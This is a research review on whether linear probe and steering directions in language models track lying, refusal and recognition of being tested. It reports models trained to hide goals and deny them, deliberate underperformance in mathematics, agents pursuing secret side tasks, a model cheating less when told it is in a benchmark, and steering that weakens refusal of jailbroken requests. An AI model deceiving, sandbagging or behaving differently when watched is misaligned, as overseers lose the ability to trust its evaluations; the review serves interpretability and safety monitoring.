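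Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception (AUROC 0.999) than the other way (0.918). For steering, the instructed directions were usually more effective. On prompts without an instruction to deceive, adding the instructed fabrication direction raised the average fabrication rating from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. For omission, the spontaneous direction had a larger effect than the instructed one (88 compared with 76). Luikham took all these steering directions from the last prompt token, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604).

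The results fit a set of overlapping directions better than a single direction or many unrelated ones. The overlap is large enough for a probe to transfer between some kinds of deception, but when two directions have a cosine of 0.5, three quarters of each one's squared length is orthogonal to the other. Researchers who make claims about "the honesty direction" therefore need to specify which kind of dishonesty their training texts contained and how they labeled lies told on request.

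### What more varied data can achieve

The strongest positive evidence comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026). They trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, using 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages. For several kinds of text, they also included answers that a model had not written, so a probe could not use authorship as a shortcut.

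Most of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" After a true answer, "yes" is honest and "no" is a lie, while after a false answer the reverse is true. If the four combinations are equally common, neither the truth of the first answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label by itself. A follow-up question may also help with long conversations. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on statements or short chats did poorly when the lie came earlier in a longer conversation, and that adding a fixed closing sentence about truth and lies improved them considerably.

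Hollinsworth and colleagues often tested their probes by comparing the scores for the replies "Yes" and "No" to the same follow-up question. Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything in the transcript that affects both equally, much as a matched pair does in training.

The probes worked well on tasks very different from their training data. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent carries out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another, the best probe detected the harmful steps with an AUROC of 0.987. The best monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and took far more compute to run. The harmless examples included earlier steps from the same episodes, before the agent had started on its secret task, so the system prompt alone can't explain the probe's score.

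Other tests used transcripts whose wording did not reveal whether the model was lying. The models in these tests were trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One was trained to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. A probe distinguished its false denials of this goal from its true denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. In another comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. A confound in the wording can't produce that result, although the two models were trained differently.

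Results for the other hidden goals were more mixed. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, but only 0.63 for one trained to underperform in mathematics. A low score can mean that the probe missed a lie or that there was no lie to detect. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The mathematics model's score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which suggests that the model had not previously believed it had the goal. Comparing each model's own probabilities of admitting and denying a lie did about as well as the main probe across the eight models, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

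None of the probes in this study was a difference in means, but some were linear, and on most of the larger agents these scored within 0.05 of the more complex probes. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising when the full training set was used. These results make it likely that varied and balanced texts account for much of the success, but nobody has shown that a difference in means computed from the same texts would do as well. The dataset consists mostly of artificial situations, and only 5.5% of its transcripts contain reasoning.

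The Bird Labs model was trained to have its goal only when the system prompt identified a business customer. With a free-tier user, the same network denied having the same goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The probe therefore can't be detecting familiarity with Bird Labs. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may not "believe" that it has the goal. If the probe tracks the active persona's beliefs, it might also fail to flag falsehoods from a model playing a flat-earther. That would be correct under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition of a lie but a failure under von Klinski's.

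## Do refusal directions track refusal, harmfulness or topic?

A refusal is easier to observe than a lie because readers can see whether a model wrote "I can't help with that". But the requests a model refuses also differ from those it answers in harmfulness, topic and style.

### What the usual contrast mixes

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual contrast, which subtracts the mean activation over harmless requests from the mean over harmful ones. Adding the resulting direction made models refuse everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Later work often uses the same method. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) compares 450 harmful requests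 from the AdvBench dataset with 450 Alpaca instructions.

| Request | Harmful | Usually refused | Subject | Alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I poison my neighbour? | yes | yes | crime | yes |
| How do I poach an egg? | no | no | cooking | no |
| How do I kill the weeds in my lawn? | no | sometimes | gardening | yes |
| How can I forge a prescription? | yes | yes | medicine | no |

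The usual contrast consists mostly of requests like those in the top two rows, which differ in every column. The two kinds of request also come from different collections, each with its own style. Their subjects overlap a little. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) found cybersecurity tutorials, military history and romantic fiction in a pool of everyday instructions.

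Harmfulness and refusal overlap much less, because a well-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones. Some researchers also discard the exceptions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compute their directions from requests that the model refused and benign ones that it answered, which makes the aliasing perfect. If the effects add, the difference in means is

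$$\delta = a_{\text{harm}} + a_{\text{refusal}} + \sum_j D_j\,c_j,$$

where the sum covers topic, alarming words, source and style.

The two $a$ terms have different causal meanings. Harmfulness is a property of the request, so it can change the activation, whereas the model computes refusal later from the activation. At the last token of a prompt, $a_{\text{refusal}}$ is therefore the difference between activations that lead to a refusal and those that lead to an answer when the requests are equally harmful, not an effect of refusing.

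Refusal seems to depend more on whether a request is harmful than on whether it contains alarming words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) varied the two independently in small models and found that refusal mainly followed harm, though alarming words also caused some needless refusals.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They sorted requests into four groups by whether each was harmful and whether the model refused it. They therefore kept the harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused, which other researchers discard. They took activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn.

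At each position, the harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster, and the harmless requests that it answered formed another. Zhao and colleagues then checked which cluster was closer to the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the exceptions were closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to the cluster that had received the same kind of response. The model therefore seems to represent harmfulness at the earlier position and its decision whether to refuse at the later one.

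*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises the counterargument that the later position might also represent harmfulness, but wrongly. A model that mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one would refuse it, and the request's activation would be close to those of harmful requests, so clusters alone can't rule this out.

Zhao and colleagues therefore computed two directions. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the instruction, and the refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

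The low cosine is weaker evidence because the two directions differ in token position as well as in label, and a single concept could have different directions at two positions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that activations vary in effectively 8 to 15 dimensions where the model is about to reply, compared with more than 33 at tokens within the text, and argues that this difference makes low cosines between content and decision directions more likely. Computing both contrasts at both positions would give a fairer comparison.

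*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, the cosine between a harm direction and the change that accompanies refusal at the same layer never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value. Reblitz-Richardson compared refusal with moral judgement at the same token and found a cosine of 0.10 in one model. Unrelated directions can easily reach 0.41 in a space with so few dimensions, so this result is not evidence of a link between the two. The comparison also concerned judging an act to be wrong, which is different from recognising a harmful request.

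If the effects of harmfulness and refusal are perpendicular and equally long, the usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. That direction would be misleading for harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses.

### The reply-inversion test

Since both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which they would have different effects. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises harm should now give the agreeable answer. Their worked cases are:

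| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (when added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (when subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the verdict in both cases. The refusal direction generally left the verdict on harmless requests at "No", and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it doesn't change the model's judgement of harm.

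A reader of their online summary objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer it. The reader argued that if the refusal direction produced only this word, it had not produced a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal rate" in this test means the rate of "No" answers, and that they had named the direction for its function, which is to make the model produce whatever words express refusal in the context. They agreed that it would be interesting to know whether models represent declining to answer as a concept or merely produce such words. They expected that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

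The bomb case supports the reader's concern. Adding the refusal direction there changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", probably because it pushed the model towards the word "No" rather than because the model now considered the bomb harmless. The same push could hide a changed judgement about the cake, so the test is better evidence that the harmfulness direction affects judgements of harm than that the refusal direction does not.

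Researchers could test whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusing words by also running the test with the answers swapped, so that "No" means the request could cause harm. A harmfulness direction should push answers about harmless requests towards "Certainly" in the original version and "No" in the swapped one, while a direction for refusing words should push them towards "No" in both.

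Separating the concepts can also help detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness clusters that, on Qwen2, identified 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion. Llama Guard 3, a model trained for this task, identified 17.8%.

### Several directions with similar effects

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. They may lack an ability, such as tasting food, or the request may be too vague to answer. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance, each from 32 requests in that category and 32 benign ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety and content rules formed one cluster, and those for missing abilities and vague requests formed another.

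Their test set had 50 requests in each of four groups, split by whether the request was harmful or benign and whether the unsteered model refused or answered it, so the refusal rate before steering was 50% for both harmful and benign requests. At the main strength tested on Gemma, all 11 directions raised both rates to at least 92%. The directions differed more at moderate strengths, and the safety directions took effect at lower strengths than the others. The wording of the refusals also depended on the direction. A direction computed from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about being an AI, and one computed from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

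Different directions can have similar effects if they share a component. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared component and one of its own, and all these components are equally long and perpendicular to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, and adding any direction also adds the shared component. The measured cosines are consistent with this, but they do not show that the shared component represents refusal. Ten of the 11 directions subtract activations from the same pool of benign requests, so anything unusual about that pool appears in all ten.

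Joad and colleagues checked whether topic could explain the differences between categories. They sorted the requests into 18 subjects and found that every category covered many of them. Politics and law occurred in all 11 categories. Category and subject are therefore not perfectly confounded, but some subjects could still be more common in some categories than in others. The check also didn't compare the subjects of the refused requests with those of the benign pool.

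They then rewrote requests to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the subject the same. Turning safety requests into requests for abilities the model lacks raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had smaller effects, and two had none. The directions therefore carry some information about the reason for refusing that does not come from the subject.

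The claim that "refusal has a single direction" can mean that adding one vector is enough to make a model refuse almost anything. The results support this, and each of 11 different vectors has this effect. The claim can also mean that all refusals have the same internal cause, which is unlikely given the differences in geometry and wording.

### Dependence on persona

Zhong and Li studied how refusal depends on whether a model adopts a more or less compliant persona. The cosine between the compliant-persona direction and the refusal direction was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, but the persona still strongly affected whether the models refused. When a compliant persona had lowered Llama's refusal rate, removing the persona component in a late layer brought the rate back to 96.8%, close to its normal 97.4%. Removing a random direction made no difference.

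Adding the refusal direction in late layers also restored some refusals, but adding it in earlier layers did not. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona affects whether the model expresses a refusal, rather than whether it computes one. If so, an activation can score high on a refusal direction from an earlier layer even when the model then complies.

Refusal and persona interact. Zhong and Li computed their direction under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", so it describes refusals by that persona, and its effect may differ under another. Because they used the usual contrast, the persona may affect a mixture of harmfulness and refusal. They also tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

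### Needless and warranted refusals

Some models refuse harmless requests, such as a request to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering methods meant to reduce this *over-refusal*. They call an intervention *specific* if it changes only the intended behaviour, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it still refuses harmful requests. Robust specificity means it still refuses them when someone disguises them with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

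The table shows changes in percentage points for the difference in means, in a version meant to preserve warranted refusals.

| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Safe responses to plain harmful requests | Safe responses to disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8 | −4 | −28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +10 | −2 | −16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +32 | −8 | −15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +18 | +4 | −16 |

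All four models became much less safe on disguised harmful requests, although their general abilities hardly changed and the intervention would have seemed fairly safe in a test on plain harmful requests. The same happened, to varying degrees, with the other four methods.

For example, suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5 on some internal scale. Plain harmful requests score 10, while disguised harmful requests and the prop knife request score 6. If an intervention lowers every score by 2, the model still refuses plain harmful requests and correctly answers the prop knife request, but it also answers the disguised harmful ones. Consistent with this, Goyal and Daumé found that disguised harmful requests had activations close to those of harmless requests.

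To protect warranted refusals, they added refusals of harmful requests to the examples of desired behaviour, which otherwise contained only helpful answers. The undesired examples were all needless refusals, so this removed only part of the confound. If the three kinds of desired example were equally common, a third of the desired responses were refusals, and by the bias formula two thirds of the general refusal component remained in the direction. This may be why the results were similar without the added examples.

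Another method projects out a direction for warranted refusal. Safety on disguised requests still fell by 9 to 25 points, but in every model it fell less than with the difference in means. The projected-out direction came from the usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests, so it was probably confounded itself.

### When matching on topic fails

Petrov found that contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics gave no working refusal direction in one small Qwen model, although the usual unmatched contrast did.

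This could mean that the usual direction was mostly topic. The matched difference was about a tenth as long as the unmatched one, so topic probably accounted for most of the unmatched difference's length. But we can't tell from length which part affects refusals. Petrov's explanation is that the topic component is inert and that the refusal component left after matching was too small to have an effect.

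Alternatively, matching may have removed part of the concept, which is the over-matching problem described earlier. If safety training taught the model to be wary of the subject of hacking, that wariness contributes to its refusals, but it would also be present for harmless questions about hacking. Subtracting the mean activation for harmless hacking questions from the mean for harmful ones would then cancel it. This is a mistake only if the estimand includes everything that leads to a refusal.

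The experiment can't distinguish between these readings. It used one model with an unusual architecture and one set of requests, as Petrov acknowledges. A direct test would score new requests along both directions, using subjects where the model refuses some requests and answers others. If the unmatched direction separates subjects but not refused from answered requests within a subject, it mostly tracks topic. If the matched direction separates refused from answered requests within a subject, matching has preserved information about refusal, even if the direction is too weak for steering.

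### A dataset that would separate them

No published dataset appears to separate all of these properties at once. A dataset that did would include, for each of, say, ten subjects, all eight combinations of whether the request is harmful, whether the model refuses it and whether it contains alarming words. With 50 requests in each, as in Joad and colleagues' test set, the total would be 4,000.

| Request | Wording | Model refuses | Model answers |
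|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | alarming | easy to fill | very hard |
| Harmful | plain | easy | hard |
| Harmless | alarming | hard | easy |
| Harmless | plain | very hard | easy |

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) offers two patterns for the requests. It pairs a request for a factual explanation with a request for persuasion about the same event or institution. It also places alarming words in harmless contexts, such as "shoot" in competitive games and "morphine" in academic chemistry.

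Models rarely refuse harmless requests in plain words, but a system prompt can make them do so. One prompt could tell the model to answer only questions about cooking, and another, worded the same way, only questions about computing. Each harmless question on these topics would then be refused under one prompt and answered under the other, so neither the question nor the prompt alone would predict the response. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that such refusals may differ from safety refusals, so the dataset should also include needless refusals that occur without such instructions.

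The hardest cells to fill are those for harmful requests that the model answers. Researchers can look for such requests among mild cases, such as inventing an excuse to avoid jury duty, without weakening the model. The refused requests in the comparison must then be equally mild, or severity becomes a confound. If these cells stay empty, the other cells are enough under the additive model. Among harmless requests, refused minus answered gives the refusal component, and among refused requests, harmful minus harmless gives the effect of harmfulness. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that deliberately couples the two directions, which would probably make mismatches between harmfulness and refusal even rarer.

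The response labels need a strict definition of refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a response as a refusal only if the assistant states that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. Warnings and silent changes of subject don't count. In Joad and colleagues' check against human labels, matching stock phrases was less accurate than a trained classifier, agreeing with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses rather than 96.3%. If 10% of responses are mislabelled, a cell with few true examples could consist mostly of errors.

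Researchers should compute the harmfulness and refusal directions at both token positions and test them on topics not used to compute them. The harmfulness direction should separate harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.9, both when the model refuses and when it answers. The refusal direction should reach the same AUROC when separating refusals from answers among equally harmful requests. The most informative comparison is between refused harmless requests and answered harmful ones. The harmfulness direction should rank the harmful requests higher, and the refusal direction should rank the refused ones higher. An equal mixture of the two directions would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on this comparison. Harmless requests with alarming words should also score lower on the harmfulness direction than harmful requests in plain words.

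Steering with the refusal direction should make the model decline harmless requests without changing its verdicts on harm under either version of the reply-inversion test. Steering with the harmfulness direction should change those verdicts under both versions. If the refusal direction works for only one kind of refusal, a single direction is not enough to represent refusal. If the refusal direction can't predict responses on new subjects at all, while the usual direction still does well on the usual data, the usual direction's success probably comes mostly from harmfulness, topic or style.

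## Do evaluation-awareness directions track recognition of a test?

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers can't check an evaluation-awareness direction against the model's output, as they can a refusal direction.

They want such a check because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model could appear benign during an evaluation and behave differently once deployed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increases covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduces it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment with a single task that invites cheating. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark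 of agent behaviour lowered the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the previous version's rate (57% to 53%).

Researchers can measure recognition by asking the model. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), for example, appends questions to a transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation or from real use. But asking changes the prompt, and a model may notice a test only because of the question. Researchers can also count how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains why that count is ambiguous. When the UK AI Security Institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet the rate of spontaneous mentions was lower for Opus 4.6, at 2.3% compared with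 11.0% for Opus 4.5. If a direction in the activations does measure recognition, it could reveal it even when the model never mentions being tested.

### Purpose and format

A benchmark question is typically self-contained and neutral in tone, and often has four lettered options, while an ordinary chat message is more likely to ask for an email or a piece of code. A direction computed by contrasting the two therefore includes the effect of these differences as well as any effect of recognising a test.

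The test data often have the same problem. A common test set has 200 synthetic multiple-choice questions labelled as testing and 200 real user requests labelled as deployment. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to testing, and words such as "write" and "message" pointed to deployment.

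A teacher and a benchmark designer could write the same question about photosynthesis, so a model can only infer a prompt's purpose from cues, such as its format. If four lettered options lead a model to recognise a test, part of the format's effect on the activations comes through recognition, and part would occur without it. Only the second part is a confound. Holding format fixed removes both parts, so a direction that fails to generalise across formats may still have reflected recognition in the original texts.

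### Crossing format with context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a crossed dataset to test how much these directions depend on format:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats |

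Devbunova used the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the rewriting. Devbunova matched the lengths of the ordinary ShareGPT messages to those of the benchmark questions, then trained two logistic-regression probes on activations from a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and ordinary chats, in which format and context always vary together. The second probe was trained on all four combinations of format and context. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

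| Prompts | Standard probe | Four-cell probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual dialogue turns | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary ShareGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed format in all four cells. It classified almost none of the chats as evaluation after they were rewritten in an academic tone with the same structure, so formal language was not the reason. The probe also classified every prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment. Those prompts come from tests, but they are worded as free-form requests.

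Only two of the four cells represent their labels well. The first turn of a MuTual dialogue may be an ordinary remark with no task attached. A model that reads it has little reason to suspect a test, so the standard probe's 0.0% may be right about recognition even though it is wrong about the label. Similarly, a chat message turned into a four-option question looks like a test, and a model could reasonably take it for one. The 94.5% would then reflect a failure to track where the text came from, even though the probe tracked what the model concluded.

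The four-cell probe's success is also ambiguous. Every deployment prompt started as a ShareGPT message and no evaluation prompt did, so source is still completely confounded with context. The held-out prompts come from the same sources, so the probe could score well by detecting the subjects people raise in chats. Testing it on prompts from new sources in all four cells would help settle this.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same four cells but asked models to classify the prompts. The best of 32 models reached an AUROC of only 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, because it classified nearly everything in benchmark format as an evaluation. Some models therefore seem to judge by format themselves, which makes it less likely that format is only a confound in the probe.

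### Thirty-six framings of the same task

Researchers can avoid the contrast between benchmarks and chats by putting the same task after two announcements, one describing a test and the other real use. But there are many ways to announce a test. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, and combined them into 36 pairs. One evaluation framing describes a trial monitored by human supervisors. The deployment framings include a private everyday chat and a job that an agent is halfway through. The task text was byte-for-byte identical in every condition. For each pair, Noël computed a difference-in-means direction in each of ten models from four families, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

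Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Using only the last token instead of an average over the prompt gave nearly the same result (0.3520).

The high agreement across tasks does not show that the direction is valid, because the same announcement precedes every task and its effects do not average out. A direction computed from just one task had a similarity of 0.9925 to the full direction.

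Noël also split the directions into parts. About 27.3% of their variance was common to all framings, 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. Two directions that share neither framing should therefore have a cosine of only about 0.27. The average of 0.3749 is higher because some pairs share one framing. If the parts are perpendicular, the cosine with the common part is √0.273, or 0.52, for a single direction and about 0.83 for the average of all 36.

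The common part is the best candidate for a general representation of being tested, but it could also contain a confound that occurs in every pair. For example, the private-chat and agent framings both contain a statement that nobody is grading the exchange, and a third framing, about an application serving its users, contains a similar statement. The monitored-trial framing contains no such denial. If the other framings follow this pattern, the common part includes an effect of negation.

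### Does awareness grow with model size?

Studies usually score a direction by how well it separates the 400 test prompts. Noël's score, which follows theirs, is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 across layers. AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.3 both score 0.2. The table shows scores for four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, using the monitored-trial framing with three deployment framings.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
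|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Application serving its users | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of tests, while one who chose the third would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

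A correlation over four models is weak evidence for any claim about size. However, chance differences between test prompts don't explain the disagreement. When Noël refitted the slopes on separate halves of the test prompts, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, which implies a reliability of 0.874 for the full set. Positive and negative correlations also both appeared in two other model families, though positive ones were more common there (67% for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2).

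The effect of framing may explain why two studies disagree about model size. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rises with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, did not find this pattern across 11 models. As size increased, scores rose and fell in Qwen2.5 and fell steadily in Gemma 2. The overall correlations from both studies lie within the range that Noël produced by changing the framing.

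### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël measured the influence of framing with *generalizability theory*, a method from psychology for measurements that depend on the choice of questions and examiners. It splits the variance of the scores into parts due to the model, the framing, the test prompts (the items) and their interactions. An interaction between model and framing means that different framings rank the models differently. For example, in the table above, the 0.5B model ranks last in its model family in one row and first in another.

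Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and items.

The usual summary is a coefficient for how reliably a design ranks the models, where 1 is perfect. With $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of items, it is

$$R = \frac{V_M}{V_M + \dfrac{V_{MF}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{MI}}{n} + \dfrac{V_R}{kn}}.$$

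Here $V_M$ is the variance between models, $V_{MF}$ is the interaction of model and framing, $V_{MI}$ is the interaction of model and items, and $V_R$ is the remainder. Adding items shrinks only the last two terms of the denominator. The large term, $V_{MF}$, is divided by the number of framings, which is one in most studies.

The coefficient was 0.018 for one framing and one sample of items. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because they would make every score more precise without resolving the contradictory rankings. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, still below the conventional standard of 0.80, because the measured differences between these models were so small. If the true differences are as large as the published scores suggest, about nine framings would be enough to meet that standard. A stricter calculation, which counts evaluation and deployment framings separately,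 requires 56 evaluation framings.

The 0.8% is a rough figure. It comes from four of the ten models, and the corresponding shares were 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. The share would also be small if the models were equally aware of tests, and it depends on how varied a set of framings Noël chose. In all three families, though, framing changed the ranking more than the choice of items did.

Calculation details that papers rarely report mattered even more. Noël tried 12 variants that all fit one published description but differed in details such as which layers counted and how the prompt file marked line breaks. The choice of variant accounted for 27.5% of the variance.

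### Directions without content

Because the score takes the best of 24 to 36 layers and ignores the sign, even a meaningless direction scores above zero. To measure this effect, Noël randomly flipped the sign of the difference for each of Manek's prompt pairs before averaging, a form of the placebo-label controls described earlier. The resulting directions had average scores between 70% and 116% of the published ones. For the 7B Qwen2.5 model, the published score was 0.190 (an AUROC of 0.690), while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on how Noël formatted the prompts.

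The sign-flipped directions are probably not close enough to the original one to cause a serious problem here, though they can be, as in the sycophancy experiment described earlier. Individually, Manek's pairs typically had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction, so the flipped directions should mostly point elsewhere. They can still score well because the two halves of the test set differ so much in wording and format that many unrelated directions separate them to some extent.

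The published directions may still carry some information about whether a model recognizes a test. In one of the four models, the direction beat its control by at least two standard deviations under one prompt format, and in two others it did so under the other format. But no model's direction did so under both formats, and the published materials don't record which format produced the scores.

Noël then re-examined one claim from each of the two studies. Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation between score and size survived a correction for choosing the best layer, falling only from 0.600 to 0.561. The check was limited because it used neither new framings nor sign-flipped directions, as the materials needed for them were not available.

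The data can't establish Manek's main claim that the layer where the two groups separate best moves from late in small models to early in large ones, though the shift may be real. Neighbouring layers had such close scores that resampling the test prompts moved the best layer across 26% of the network in a typical model and 83% in the worst case.

### Sixteen matched pairs

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) offers more favourable evidence. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, matched in topic, style and length. The prompts in each pair differ only in words that indicate evaluation or deployment, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". Heidari and colleagues computed the mean difference at the last token in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.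 They tested the resulting direction on 100 real chats from WildChat and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated the test with ten samples of prompts.

In every model, the direction had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. Adding the direction, signed to point towards evaluation, also made three of the four steered models talk more about being tested, raising a judge model's ratings by up to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The fourth model responded irregularly and sometimes returned nothing. But the direction did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value and was mostly no stronger than with random directions. This is only weak evidence that the direction doesn't track recognition of a test, because at least 93.9% of the responses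 were rated zero and a model may recognise a test without saying so.

The matched pairs meet the objection that the direction was built from multiple-choice layouts or benchmark topics, since neither differs within a pair. They do not meet these objections:

- The test prompts are unmatched. MASK prompts and WildChat messages differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, so a direction that represents being evaluated could separate them partly because its effect overlaps with that of format.
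- The 16 pairs are a small sample of possible wordings. The quoted pair also contrasts an AI with a human user, which is a different property from whether the exchange is a test.
- The figure of 0.7 is for the best layer. Several layers fell below chance, especially in the Olmo models. In the Nemotron model, averaging over all tokens reversed the direction's ranking in the middle and late layers, giving an AUROC of about 0.3.

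Donnelly and colleagues tested a direction from the same set of pairs in a way that avoids the first objection. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, while seldom mentioning tests in its reasoning. The symbol labels each prompt, so they could compare prompts from the same dataset. They computed the direction in the original model, which had not learned the symbol's meaning, and read the trained model's activations before it began to reason.

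| Prompts | AUROC for predicting the symbol |
|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 |
| BBH, a reasoning benchmark | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.443 |

The only high score, on BBH, can be explained by the first word of the prompt, which is either "Answer" or "Make" and alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. On the other three sets, the direction scored at or slightly below chance. Comparing prompts within a dataset removes the differences between sources that may have helped the direction in Heidari and colleagues' test, though the two tests also used different models.

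On HarmBench, steering with the same direction towards evaluation raised the share of answers with the symbol from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. The direction therefore affects something connected with the model's belief about tests, even though it does not indicate when the model holds that belief. The training may also have changed how the model represents tests, so that a direction from the original model would fit poorly.

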